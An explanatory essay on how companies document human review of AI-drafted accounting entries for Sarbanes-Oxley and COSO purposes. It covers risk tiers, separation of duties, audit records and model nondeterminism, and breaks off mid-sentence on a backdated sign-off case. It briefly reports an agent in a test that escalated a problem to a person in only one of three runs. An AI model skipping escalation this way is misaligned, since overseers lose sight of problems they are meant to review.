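# Human review as audit evidence when AI helps prepare the accounts

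## The financial close, internal control and the work AI now does

The financial close is the work a company does after a month, quarter or year ends to complete and check its accounts for that period. Much of it is repetitive, such as matching payments to invoices, comparing two lists that should agree, and writing up why a cost rose. Companies have begun to give parts of this work to AI systems, and a person usually reviews and approves the result. The company keeps a record of that review and later shows it to its compliance staff, internal auditors and outside audit firm as evidence that its controls over the accounts work.

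In the United States, such evidence has legal consequences. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The act requires public companies to report every year on whether their controls over financial reporting are effective.

### One month-end close

Suppose a manufacturer with one foreign subsidiary is closing its books for March. Its accountants begin with the cut-off, which determines which transactions belong to March and which to April. If a customer took delivery on 31 March, the sale belongs to March, even if the invoice went out two days later.

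Staff then complete the subledgers, the detailed books that each cover one kind of item, such as what each customer owes, what the company owes each supplier, payroll or inventory. They close each completed subledger to further March entries and post its total to the general ledger, the master record used to prepare the financial statements.

Then the accountants reconcile the accounts, which means comparing a ledger balance with another record of the same thing and explaining each difference. If the ledger shows $1,212,000 in the bank and the bank statement shows $1,230,000, someone has to explain the $18,000 difference. Suppliers may not have cashed their cheques yet. If nobody can explain the difference, an entry is probably missing or wrong.

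The factory used electricity throughout March, but the supplier will not send the bill until mid-April, so an accountant estimates the cost from meter readings at $40,000. The accountant records this estimate, called an accrual, as a March journal entry in the ledger. Under the rule of double entry, each journal entry records the same amount twice, as a debit to one account and a credit to another. Debits increase assets and expenses, while credits increase liabilities, equity and income. Here the accountant debits $40,000 to electricity expense and credits $40,000 to accrued liabilities, the account for bills still to come.

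Suppose the accountant types $4,000 instead of $40,000 on both sides of the entry. The ledger accepts the entry because it balances, but March profit before tax is now $36,000 too high and the company's debts are $36,000 too low. Checking that debits equal credits would not reveal the error.

Besides accruals, staff make month-end journal entries to record depreciation, move items out of the wrong accounts and correct errors found during reconciliation. The parent company then consolidates the accounts. It translates the subsidiary's accounts into dollars, adds them to its own and removes any transactions between the two, because a sale to its own subsidiary is not a sale to an outside customer.

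Once the figures are combined, someone does the variance analysis, comparing March with February, the budget and March of last year, and explaining the large changes. Electricity is recorded at $4,000, down from $41,000 in February. If the company requires an explanation for every change above $25,000, someone will find the mistake, but if the threshold is $50,000, nobody has to investigate the drop. Finally, the controller, who manages the accounting department, approves the accounts and locks the period against further entries.

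### Controls and what can go wrong with them

A control is an action or rule meant to prevent a misstatement, or to detect and correct it in time. An example of a preventive control is a system setting that blocks any manual entry above $10,000 until a second person approves it. Variance analysis is a detective control because it is used to find errors already in the books. The $10,000 rule would not catch the mistyped $4,000 accrual, which shows why companies do not depend on a single control. Accountants call the whole set of such processes internal control over financial reporting, or ICFR. It is meant to provide reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable, which is a high standard but not a guarantee.

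When management publishes a figure, it makes several claims about it, which auditors call assertions. For the accrued electricity bill, these include existence (the company owes the money), completeness (it has left out nothing that it owes), valuation (the amount is right), rights and obligations (the debt is the company's and not, say, its landlord's), and presentation (the item appears in the right place with the right explanation). The typing mistake is a failure of valuation. Forgetting the accrual altogether would be a failure of completeness, which is harder for a reviewer to spot because even carefully checking every entry in a queue won't reveal one that nobody drafted.

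KPMG's manual for managers, *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), distinguishes the risk of material misstatement from the process risk point. The first is what could be wrong in the accounts, here the accrued liability. The second is where and how the error could get in, here when someone keys in an estimate. Companies commonly keep a risk and control matrix, a table that links each important account and assertion to the controls that address its risks. A review that isn't in the matrix may still be useful, but nobody has specified which error it is supposed to stop.

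A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to influence the decisions of people who use the financial statements. For a company that earns $50 million a year, a $36,000 misstatement is normally far too small to be material. But even a small error could be material if it turned a loss into a profit or hid the breach of a loan condition.

A control deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow staff, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. The $50,000 threshold would be a design deficiency if errors below it could add up to a material misstatement. If the threshold is sensible but the reviewer approves the analysis without opening it, that is an operating deficiency. US auditing standards grade deficiencies by severity. A significant deficiency deserves the attention of the people who oversee financial reporting.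 A material weakness is a more severe deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going undetected.

A material weakness is defined by what could happen, so a company can have one in a year when every published figure is correct. Correct figures therefore do not by themselves show that the controls worked. Management cannot call the company's ICFR effective if even one material weakness exists at the end of the year.

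Management at most US companies judges the effectiveness of internal control against the 2013 *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint venture of five accounting and finance associations, published the framework and in 2026 issued guidance on generative AI. KPMG's handbook lists the framework's five components: the control environment (the standards and attitudes set from the top), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. Seventeen principles support these components, which must all be present, functioning and working together. Reviewing a reconciliation is a control activity, while checking whether such reviews take place and still address current risks is monitoring.

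### Who does what

The preparer drafts the accrual and attaches the meter readings. The reviewer, who should be someone else, examines the draft, asks about anything odd and signs off, marking the item as approved with a signature or a click. The controller is responsible for the whole close. A compliance team, called the SOX team in many companies after the Act, keeps the risk and control matrix, gathers evidence that people performed the controls, and often tests those controls on management's behalf.

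Internal auditors also work for the company, but they are separate from the accounting department and report to the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees financial reporting. The external auditor is an independent firm that gives one opinion on the financial statements and, at larger companies, another on ICFR. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of US public companies and inspects the firms that perform those audits.

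When AI drafts the accrual, it does some or all of the preparer's work, and the person who used to prepare the entry may now review it. The other roles do not change. Most people in those roles are not present for the review and instead see the record it leaves.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley duties

Under section 302 of the Act, the chief executive and the chief financial officer certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth, that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition, and that they are responsible for its controls. They also state that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant deficiencies, material weaknesses and any fraud by people with a significant role in those controls. Neither officer is likely to have looked at the electricity accrual, so they depend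 on the people below them, whom many companies ask to sign narrower certifications.

Section 404 has two parts that matter here. Under 404(a), management assesses once a year whether ICFR was effective at year-end and publishes its conclusion. Under 404(b), the company's auditor examines ICFR as well and reports on it, a step known as the attestation. Nearly all public companies owe the 404(a) assessment. Far fewer need the attestation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, decides which ones mainly by public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to change the system, also describes the existing rules:

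| Class of company | Main entry test | Management's assessment, 404(a) | Auditor's attestation, 404(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filer | Public float of $700 million or more | Yes | Yes |
| Accelerated filer | Public float of at least $75 million but below $700 million, and annual revenue of $100 million or more | Yes | Yes, unless it is an emerging growth company |
| Non-accelerated filer | Everyone else | Yes | No |

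An emerging growth company has less than $1.235 billion in annual revenue, is within about five years of its first public share sale, and has not become a large accelerated filer. A company must also have reported to the SEC for a year and filed one annual report before it can enter either accelerated class. The exit thresholds are lower than the entry thresholds, so a company does not change class with every dip in its share price. A large accelerated filer drops down a class only when its float falls below $560 million. In 2024, large accelerated filers made up 35.4% of registrants and 98.8% of total public float. Non-accelerated filers, which need no attestation, made up 51.9% of registrants.

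The SEC's May 2026 proposal would sharply reduce the number of companies that need an auditor's attestation on internal control. Only companies with a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and at least five years of public reporting would count as large accelerated filers. The SEC estimates that these companies make up 19.2% of registrants and 93.5% of total public float. All others would be non-accelerated filers and would not need an attestation. Every public company's management would still have to assess internal control, according to Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*.

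The SEC bases its case on cost, because much of the expense of an attestation is fixed and so weighs most on smaller companies. It hopes that lighter duties will persuade more of them to go public and stay public. It also grants that the attestation has benefits, including revealing material weaknesses that management had missed or described as less serious. The law professor Georgiev (2026) objected in a comment letter that about 81% of the domestic registrants the SEC analysed would be exempt from the attestation by default, and that the exemption would be permanent, whereas Congress had designed a temporary one for young companies. *Audit Committee Insights* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents US audit firms, reports that the CAQ's advisory council on audit committees called 404(b) an important investor protection and the $2 billion threshold too broad. Audit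 firms also have a financial stake, since they could lose more than $400 million in fees, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026).

Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026), a law firm alert dated 1 September, said the SEC was widely expected to finalise the rules soon. At the end of October they were still proposals, and the thresholds in the table apply until a final rule takes effect. If a company no longer needed the attestation, the record of a review would still support management's assessment and the officers' certifications, but no outside firm would have to give an opinion on whether the review worked as a control.

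### AI in the close in late 2026

The lightest use of AI in the close is drafting. A language model writes a first explanation of why freight costs rose, and an accountant corrects it. A model inside the accounting software does more when it proposes which payment settles which invoice, or which account a purchase belongs to. The most extensive use is agents, AI systems that carry out a chain of steps with little prompting. An agent that runs a bank reconciliation can fetch the statement, match it against the ledger, investigate the unmatched items, draft a correcting entry and refer anything it could not resolve to a person.

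*AI in Financial Reporting*, a guide from BDO, another large accounting firm, lists journal entries, pricing, estimates, account mapping, ledger postings and reconciliations among the areas where companies may find AI in use. In November, O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* that AI had moved beyond operational and analytical tasks into the estimates and judgments that external auditors review. In the electricity example, an AI system that copies $40,000 from an accountant's worksheet into a journal entry is doing an operational task, while one that decides on the $40,000 is making an estimate.

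Two papers from mid-2026 disagree about how much finance departments use AI to prepare the accounts. In July, KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* described AI as "largely restricted" from core financial statement preparation, journal entry processing and reporting, because finance departments worried about governance and about whether anyone could audit the results. A month earlier, Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of senior finance managers and one of COSO's five sponsors, had described AI as already embedded in journal entry processing, close workflows and variance analysis. FEI's paper, *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?*, treats how to govern AI as the only remaining question.

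Neither FEI nor KPMG gives a count of companies or journal entries that could settle their disagreement. Both also have something to sell. FEI's article ends by offering its control framework for $195, and KPMG sells advice and assurance on AI. KPMG draws on its dealings with controllers and chief accounting officers, who know best what they have approved. But KPMG also reports that staff adopt AI tools on their own, largely unseen by the people who oversee the accounts, and that executives find it increasingly hard to certify that AI is not materially embedded in their financial reporting. CAQ warns of "invisible AI", features that arrive inside the business software a company already runs, and of "shadow AI", tools that employees use outside approved channels. The most likely explanation for much of the disagreement seems to be that KPMG is describing what companies permit, while FEI is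 describing what their software and staff already do.

The closest thing to an adoption figure is a poll that KPMG published with its account. It asked respondents about their organisation's approach to AI. 25% reported a strong mandate from the top and a clear return on investment, 65% reported a strong mandate but a still unclear return, and 10% said individual teams were driving adoption. Nobody chose "wait and see". KPMG does not give the number of respondents, and the question covered the whole organisation, so the poll is better evidence of pressure to adopt AI than of its use in the close.

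According to KPMG, external auditors now ask clients directly whether AI is used in financial reporting, in some cases every quarter. Finance departments worry that generative AI may not give the same output twice, which makes it hard to build a control on it and demonstrate that control to an outsider. Some early adopters get around this by having AI write a program that does the matching. The program runs the same way every month, and an auditor can read it and rerun it, but any error in it can also recur every month.

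According to KPMG, most finance leaders are comfortable with AI that supports a human decision but uneasy about AI that performs a control by itself, so they involve a person in almost every use. FEI's framework lists human oversight as one of four approaches that a company can use alone or together. The others are testing the system's performance, checking one model's output against another's, and monitoring the results with data analytics.

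## When human review of AI output counts as a control

Suppose the manufacturer in the March example now has an AI agent draft its electricity accrual. The agent misreads the meter worksheet and drafts an entry for $4,000 instead of $40,000. The reviewer, a senior accountant, is authorized to approve accruals of up to $50,000. She sees that the entry uses the right accounts and that the debit equals the credit, and she clicks "approve". The system posts the entry and stores her name and the time.

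An approval can authorise an entry, make the approver answerable for it, and detect errors in it. Here it authorised the entry, because the approver is one of the few people company policy allows to approve accruals. It also made her answerable, because anyone who later asks why March electricity is $36,000 too low will find her name on the entry. It did not detect the error, because she never compared the $4,000 with the meter readings.

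Clicking to approve an entry is enough to authorise it and make the reviewer answerable for it, much as signing a contract binds the signer. But finding an error requires the reviewer to do something before clicking, such as opening the worksheet, and an assistant with no power to approve entries could do that just as well.

Whether a reviewer's approval counts as a control depends on the risk. An employee who has stolen cash might try to hide the loss by recording a fictitious expense, and requiring a second person's approval makes that harder. The same approval does little to catch a wrong amount unless the second person compares the amount with its source. If the company's risk and control matrix lists the approval as the control over the valuation of accrued liabilities, the actual control is that comparison, and clicking to approve only records that the comparison is finished.

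### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO issued *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) on 23 February 2026. It concludes that companies should treat generative AI's outputs as claims that need validation, because the technology is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong. In the electricity example, the claim is that the meter readings support an accrual of $4,000, and anyone who opens the worksheet can see that they do not.

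The riskier an output is, the more a person should do to corroborate it. Emett and colleagues ask companies to consider what an error could do, how fast the harm could spread and how hard the error would be to detect. A clumsy AI-drafted explanation of freight costs does little harm, and the controller will read it. An agent that assigns 3,000 supplier invoices to accounts can apply one wrong rule to all of them before anyone checks. Where the impact could be significant, Emett and colleagues suggest keeping the AI's assistance separate from the decision, so that people still use their own judgment.

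The reviewer must also be able to recognise an error. Emett and colleagues describe an internal audit team whose AI assigned a control-testing project to a junior employee because an expertise tag was wrong. The team then added a second check on who receives high-risk work. Without that check, a junior employee's approval could have looked as complete as an expert's.

Even an expert reviewer can approve only the entries she receives. In a case that Emett and colleagues call "The Vanishing Accrual", an AI process estimated expenses from past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process failed to record the monthly accrual. The month-end variance analysis revealed the omission, but the close took longer and the problem contributed to an adjustment the following month. The accounting team then added alerts for changed billing patterns and two human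 reviews that do not consist of approving entries: the controller reviews the accrual logic at every close, and a person immediately investigates variances that exceed set thresholds.

None of this guidance is binding. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) explains that the guidance neither updates the 2013 framework nor establishes required controls, and Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* also advises against treating it as a rulebook. KPMG adds that a company that finds a fault in its AI should consider whether the fault also reveals a control deficiency. In the case of the missing accrual, fixing the AI would not determine whether there was also a control deficiency.

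The SEC has also avoided detailed rules. Deputy chief accountant Michal Dusza said in June that the technology was changing too quickly for definitive guidance (Ho, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). The chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, issued a statement on 3 December. According to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), Hohl wants more human review until a company has established that a system is reliable. The company may later check fewer outputs in real time, but it must keep human oversight. Management remains responsible for the system's design, deployment, output and monitoring, and cannot pass that responsibility to a vendor.

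### When a company relies on AI

Under COSO's working definition, a company relies on AI when management depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control is well designed or works. For example, Emett and colleagues count it as reliance when AI matches journal entries to supporting documents and management approves the entries using only the AI's output. They do not count it as reliance if AI suggests the matches and the person responsible for the control reperforms all of them or a sample, then documents the review and approval.

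Suppose the AI reports that a $12,400 repair expense matches invoice 881. If the reviewer approves the entry because of that report, the control works only as well as the AI's matching, so the company needs evidence about the AI. Emett and colleagues ask the company to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain its sampling and how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control. The model version matters because accuracy measured in March may no longer hold after the vendor updates the model in June.

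If the reviewer instead opens invoice 881 and finds the right supplier, date and amount, her conclusion holds even if the AI picked the invoice at random. The evidence then mainly needs to show what she compared. Emett and colleagues accept that a company may need proportionately less evidence here.

Reperforming a sample is harder to classify. If the AI matches 500 entries and the reviewer reperforms 25, the company posts the other 475 without anyone opening the documents. Suppose ten of the 500 matches are wrong. A random sample of 25 will miss all ten about 60% of the time. If the sample includes one, the reviewer can correct it, but the other nine remain unless she extends the check. For the 475 entries, the company depends on the AI much as it does in COSO's example of reliance. It seems safer to treat the sample as a test of the AI and keep the evidence COSO asks for when a company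 relies on AI, including the reason for the sample size.

KPMG calls AI reliance an emerging topic and notes that COSO does not prescribe how a company should make its AI reliable. But auditors already have to form a view. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that in October the American Institute of CPAs, one of COSO's sponsors, advised auditors to determine early in an audit how far a company relies on AI. That includes AI that affects the accounts indirectly, through other parts of the business.

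### Who prepares and who reviews

Companies separate duties so that no one person can both make and approve an entry. A second person may catch an honest mistake, and a dishonest employee has to deceive that person or find an accomplice.

BDO's *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes* compares three ways of booking an invoice. Traditionally, a preparer creates and submits the journal entry and a reviewer posts it. If AI generates the entry but the preparer reviews and submits it before the reviewer posts it, two people have looked at it, and BDO thinks a traditional audit approach will often remain suitable. If AI both generates and submits the entry, it replaces the preparer and only the reviewer looks at the entry, so the auditor may have to evaluate whether the automated part of the process works.

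An AI system can do a preparer's work, but the company cannot hold it accountable for that work. A company that counts AI as one of the two parties to an entry has only one accountable person instead of the two it had before. Some arrangements further weaken the separation between preparer and reviewer, even though the accounting system still lists both.

**The reviewer sees only the AI's summary.** The duties are formally separate because the AI prepares the entry and a person reviews it, but everything the reviewer knows about the entry comes from the AI, apart from her general knowledge of the business. Suppose the meter readings support an electricity cost of $40,000. If the summary gives $4,000, she may object because she remembers that February's cost was $41,000. If it gives $34,000, the figure looks plausible and she can't tell from the summary that it is wrong. A confidence score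 adds little, because it is also AI output and, as KPMG points out, needs validation too. To find the error, she needs access to the meter worksheet and has to open it.

**A person edits the AI's draft and then approves it.** Suppose the AI correctly drafts an entry for $40,000, and the reviewer raises it to $45,000 because she has heard about a tariff increase. She has now both prepared and approved the extra $5,000, so duties are no longer separate for that change, whether it is a sound correction, a mistake or a deliberate overstatement. The company can restore the separation by sending edited entries to a second person. It could reasonably exempt spelling corrections, but not a new amount, account or date.

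**One AI prepares and another checks.** No human has reviewed the entry, even if a person clicks "approve" after seeing that the two systems agree. COSO's guidance and FEI's framework both list comparison between models separately from human review. The two systems may make different mistakes, but if both use the same wrong worksheet, both can arrive at $4,000. If one employee configures both systems, that employee can introduce the same error into both, so duties are not properly separated.

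**The reviewer can also change the AI's settings.** The AI prepares the entries under her instructions, so she is partly reviewing her own work. An honest reviewer who wrote a rule to record every purchase above $1,000 as equipment will think the resulting entries are correct, because they follow her rule. A dishonest reviewer could configure the AI to leave out an accrual and then approve the month's entries. Emett and colleagues recommend separating the power to configure AI from the power to review its output.

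They count prompts among the settings that need formal approval and a version history. By that standard, a reviewer who can type "keep the accrual below $30,000" into a chat window can configure the AI. This makes it harder to keep reviewing separate from configuring than it was with older software. According to Ho, Dusza observed in June that a small, appropriate group of people could traditionally change financial reporting systems, whereas companies now expect employees at all levels to experiment with AI. A finance department too small to separate the two duties could at least have someone outside the review approve each change to the settings.

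**An agent posts entries without approval below a threshold.** The agent is the preparer, and no one reviews the entries below the threshold before they are posted. With a threshold of $10,000, the mistaken $4,000 accrual would go straight into the ledger. Small errors can also add up. An agent that understates 300 accruals by $2,000 each would understate expenses by $600,000, even if every entry stayed below the threshold.

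Duties can still be separate in this arrangement, but only in the supervision of the agent. One person can set the threshold while another investigates exceptions and unusual totals. In COSO's example of automatic posting, the threshold is the AI's confidence in a match, and more than one person must approve a change to that threshold. Hohl's statement seems to allow this arrangement once a company has established that the agent is reliable.

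### Matching human involvement to risk

Accounting firms and FEI agree that human involvement should depend on risk, but they draw the lines in different places. Elggren, Qiu and Norton (2026), in *AI for ICFR*, set out an explicit scale for the accounting firm Crowe:

| Risk tier | Examples | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Manual journal entries, fair value estimates, forecasts | Review and approve the output before use |
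| Moderate | Accounts payable accruals, reconciliations, account analysis | Monitor the process and intervene on exceptions |
| Low | Data extraction, support for matching and classification | Set the rules and periodically review the output for exceptions |

Each tier adds controls to those of the tier below, so high-risk work needs review before use as well as the monitoring and sampling required for moderate-risk work. In May, Elggren and colleagues wrote that approval before use was still the standard for most current uses that could affect estimates, disclosures or other high-risk areas. They would let a company move a task to agents that people merely monitor only if the company understands the agents' performance well and has effective monitoring and review controls.

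Whether anyone reviews an entry before posting can depend on how the company classifies the task. The electricity entry is an accounts payable accrual, so it would probably fall into the moderate tier, and nobody would look at it before posting unless something flagged the drop from $41,000 to $4,000. BDO singles out automated journal entries and accounting estimates for caution, and the accrual is both. It wants someone with the appropriate knowledge to review an AI-prepared entry before it becomes final. Deloitte advises companies to decide on review, approval and separation of duties for each use instead of by fixed tiers, considering the use's risk and how far the AI's output drives decisions or automated processes.

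FEI (2026) released its framework on 25 June. Controllers, chief accounting officers and other accounting leaders from large companies wrote it, and it covers both AI embedded in a process and AI used as a control. Under the framework, people intervene at "strategic decision points", and automation increases as systems prove reliable. Because a company can use any of the framework's four approaches alone, it does not in principle need a person to review each output. FEI says companies should choose among the approaches according to their risks and uses of AI.

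FEI focuses on outcomes and does not try to audit the inner workings of AI systems. EY, another large accounting firm, interprets COSO's guidance as "requiring" more than that, including real-time evidence of how AI shapes judgments. That word is too strong for guidance that KPMG describes as a starting point for companies to adapt.

The choice between checking outcomes and checking reasoning matters most when nobody yet knows the right answer. A reviewer can check the electricity accrual against the meter readings without knowing how the AI reached it. But if the AI estimates how many customers will fail to pay, the company may not learn the true figure for months, so the reviewer has to examine the data and assumptions. Crowe's low tier consists of objective tasks that are easy to verify, while its high tier includes judgments and estimates. Requiring the most review for the high tier makes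 sense given the stakes, but reviewers may also find it hardest to tell whether those answers are right, so more human involvement does not guarantee that they will find more errors.

### Blame and the incentive to check

FEI regards traceable accountability as a basic principle of internal control, meaning that a person reviews the work, a person approves it, and there is evidence of both. A sceptic might object that this evidence mainly establishes whom to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little power to control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator protects the technological system.

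If a manager gives a reviewer 600 AI-drafted entries to approve in four hours during a month-end close, the reviewer has 24 seconds for each. She cannot open many of the source documents, and she may not be able to reject many entries without delaying the close. If an error surfaces later, the record will show that she approved the entry, although the manager's decision to allow so little time may have done more to let the error through.

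The main reply is that answerability gives people a reason to check. A reviewer who knows her name will be on a wrong entry has more to lose by approving it unread. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' reports personally for a similar reason. Hohl also regards over-reliance on AI as a failure of human accountability, according to 观点新媒体. On this view, removing the signature would make matters worse, because nobody would have a personal reason to question the AI.

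This is a good argument for keeping a person answerable, but it works only if that person is able to check the output. Emett and colleagues say that the owner of an AI system needs both accountability for its results and the authority to change it. The same should apply to reviewers, who need the source documents, enough time to read them and the power to reject an entry. Holding a reviewer answerable without these comes close to what Elish describes.

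Making reviewers answerable for their work can encourage the wrong behaviour. Everyone notices when the books close late, but a $6,000 error in an accrual may never be found, so a reviewer who wants to avoid blame may do best to approve quickly. Emett and colleagues suggest that, where relevant, employees' performance objectives should cover accuracy and adherence to controls as well as the adoption of AI. But a company can hold reviewers to an accuracy objective only if someone looks for the errors they missed.

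## What a record of review contains

A company's SOX team may test April's reviews in September, and the external auditor may look at them in January, with little but the record to go on. A Canadian auditing standard, quoted in CPA Ontario's *Settlement Agreement* with Deloitte's Canadian firm, requires an auditor's file to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who reviewed the work, when, and how far the review went. The standard doesn't cover a company's records of its own reviews, but it is a useful test for them because they have the same kind of reader.

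### From a tick to a review someone could repeat

The most basic record is a tick in a spreadsheet column headed "Reviewed". It shows that somebody marked an electricity accrual as reviewed, but not who did so, when, or whether that person looked at the accrual.

With a log-in name and a time, a tester can check that the approver had the authority to approve an accrual, did not also prepare it, and approved it before it entered the ledger. The tester still can't tell what the approver saw. Suppose a reviewer approves an entry for $40,000 at 10:14 and a colleague changes it to $45,000 at 11:30. If the software links her approval only to the entry number, she will appear to have approved $45,000.

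To prevent this, the software can store a hash of the version she approved. A hash is a short code calculated from the entry's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) points out that a hash reveals that something changed but not what. The company therefore needs a copy of the approved version too. A tester who has both knows what the reviewer approved, but not what she compared it with.

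A log of the files the reviewer opened helps show whether she checked the evidence. If the meter worksheet was on her screen at 10:09, she could have checked it, but she may have read the wrong row or answered an email instead. If the log does not list the worksheet, she may have skipped it or used a printout.

A question is better evidence of attention. The reviewer could hardly ask "Why is this down from $41,000 in February?" without comparing the two months. The answer matters too. Mild weather would not explain a 90% drop in a factory's electricity cost, so if she accepted that answer, the record would show that she noticed the error and let it through. If she asked nothing, the record would not show whether she checked the figure and saw nothing wrong or didn't check it at all.

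A correction with a reason shows that the review caught at least one error, but not how many it missed. The reason might be that the draft used 25,000 kilowatt-hours while the meters show 250,000. Without the reason, a tester could not tell a correction from a change made to reach a profit target.

The fullest record lets another accountant repeat the review. It contains the source documents, the calculation, the difference the reviewer was prepared to tolerate, and her conclusion. The second accountant can then check whether $40,000 is right instead of relying on the reviewer's word. But the record does not prove that the reviewer did the calculation in April, because she could have written it all in September. Even a record this detailed must also show reliably who did the review, when, and on which version.

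### What AI adds to the record

Emett and colleagues ask companies to record the prompt, configuration, model version, input data, output, source references and any confidence score, in as much detail as the control requires. They also suggest attaching the reason for an override to the transaction.

These items help locate different failures. If the accrual is wrong, the saved input shows whether the worksheet was wrong or the AI misread it. The prompt shows whether someone told the AI to keep the accrual below $30,000. If the company discovers a fault in one version of the system, it can use the version number to find every other entry that version drafted. The confidence score shows what may have reassured the reviewer, and the override reason shows why she disagreed.

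Many AI systems also write an explanation of their work. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents that trade securities, calls an agent's stated reasoning "a claim to test, not a record". It ranks evidence partly by who controls it, with the agent's own account lowest, internal logs higher, and confirmation from outsiders such as brokers highest. In the electricity example, the AI's statement that it used the meter worksheet would rank below a log of the file it retrieved, and the supplier's bill would rank above both. None of the studies in the survey recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

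### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

A company may still need all of this storage, because running the prompt again later can produce a different output. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then chooses one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt gives the same output. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that outputs from models accessed through online services can vary even at that setting.

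The variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. A language model does a vast number of additions, and their order can depend on how many requests the server processes together in a batch. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's main explanation, which is that batch sizes change with server load. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may then differ.

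*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) reports that a lab got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs of one large model. In the paper's own tests on financial tasks at temperature zero, two small models gave identical output every time, while a large one was consistent in only 12.5% of runs. But each test had only 16 runs, and a single changed character counted as a difference.

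Many differences in a model's output are harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), an experiment on writing software, leading models' outputs varied superficially while the measured result stayed the same. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the hardware and batch size. For an accrual, a difference matters if it changes the amount rather than just the wording of the explanation.

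Agents can also take different steps to reach the same decision. Khatchadourian gave agents invented data problems and ran each case several times. One agent reached the same decision in all three attempts on 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, it quarantined a trade with a negative price all three times, but called a tool to escalate the problem to a person only once. During a close, an agent might likewise reach $40,000 from the meter readings in one run and by rounding February's bill in another.

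The settings in a log may not match those the model used. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that some reasoning models reject a temperature setting, while others accept but ignore it. Some of Khatchadourian's own logs recorded a temperature of zero for requests that never included the setting.

An auditor who reruns the electricity prompt in January may get $40,000 even though the reviewer received a draft for $4,000 in April. Only the original output can show what the reviewer received. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) recommends that researchers archive all outputs with their prompts and settings for this reason. An accounting archive should include rejected outputs too. If an accountant generates an estimate five times and submits the lowest, an auditor could not see that choice from a log of the final draft alone.

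### One accrual, recorded twice

Suppose the reviewer, here called Reed, finds the mistake in the $4,000 draft and sends it back. A staff accountant, Chen, enters the correction, so Reed does not have to approve her own change. A minimal record of all this is a single line: "Entry 3107, March electricity, $40,000. Approved by Reed, 3 April, 10:26." The full record answers many more of an auditor's questions:

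| Audit question | Sign-off only | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the entry, and when? | Reed, 3 April, 10:26 | The same, with proof that Reed used her own log-in and could approve up to $50,000 |
| Who prepared it? | No answer | The AI agent drafted version 1; Chen entered version 2 |
| What did the AI propose, and from what? | No answer | $4,000, with 94% confidence; saved prompt, worksheet, and model and configuration version |
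| Which version did Reed approve? | No answer | Version 2, for $40,000; its hash matches the posted entry |
| What did she compare it with? | No answer | The meter worksheet, opened at 10:04, and the supplier's price list |
| Did she question anything? | No answer | At 10:09 she asked about the fall from $41,000; Chen replied that the agent had misread the usage |
| What changed, and why? | No answer | $4,000 became $40,000 because usage was 250,000 kilowatt-hours, not 25,000 |
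| Can someone else repeat the check? | Only by finding the sources and guessing the method | Yes: 250,000 kilowatt-hours at $0.16 is $40,000 |
| Are the meter readings right? | No answer | No answer until the supplier's bill arrives |
| Did the company forget another accrual? | No answer | No answer |

The single line would look exactly the same if Reed had approved Chen's entry without opening anything.

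Emett and colleagues describe the goal as "traceability, not paperwork". Software can capture most of the full record, leaving Reed to write the question and the calculation. If writing them takes two minutes per entry, 600 entries would take 20 hours, so a company will probably want written detail only where the risk justifies it.

### How complete records can mislead

The best-documented cases of false sign-offs concern auditors' own files, not AI or companies' reviews of their accounts. In September 2021 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Canadian firm $350,000 over backdated sign-offs. Until November 2016, the firm's software let auditors choose the sign-off date for a work paper, a document recording part of an audit. An update then made the software enter the current date automatically, but it took that date from the auditor's computer, and some auditors backdated their sign-offs by changing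 their computers' clocks.

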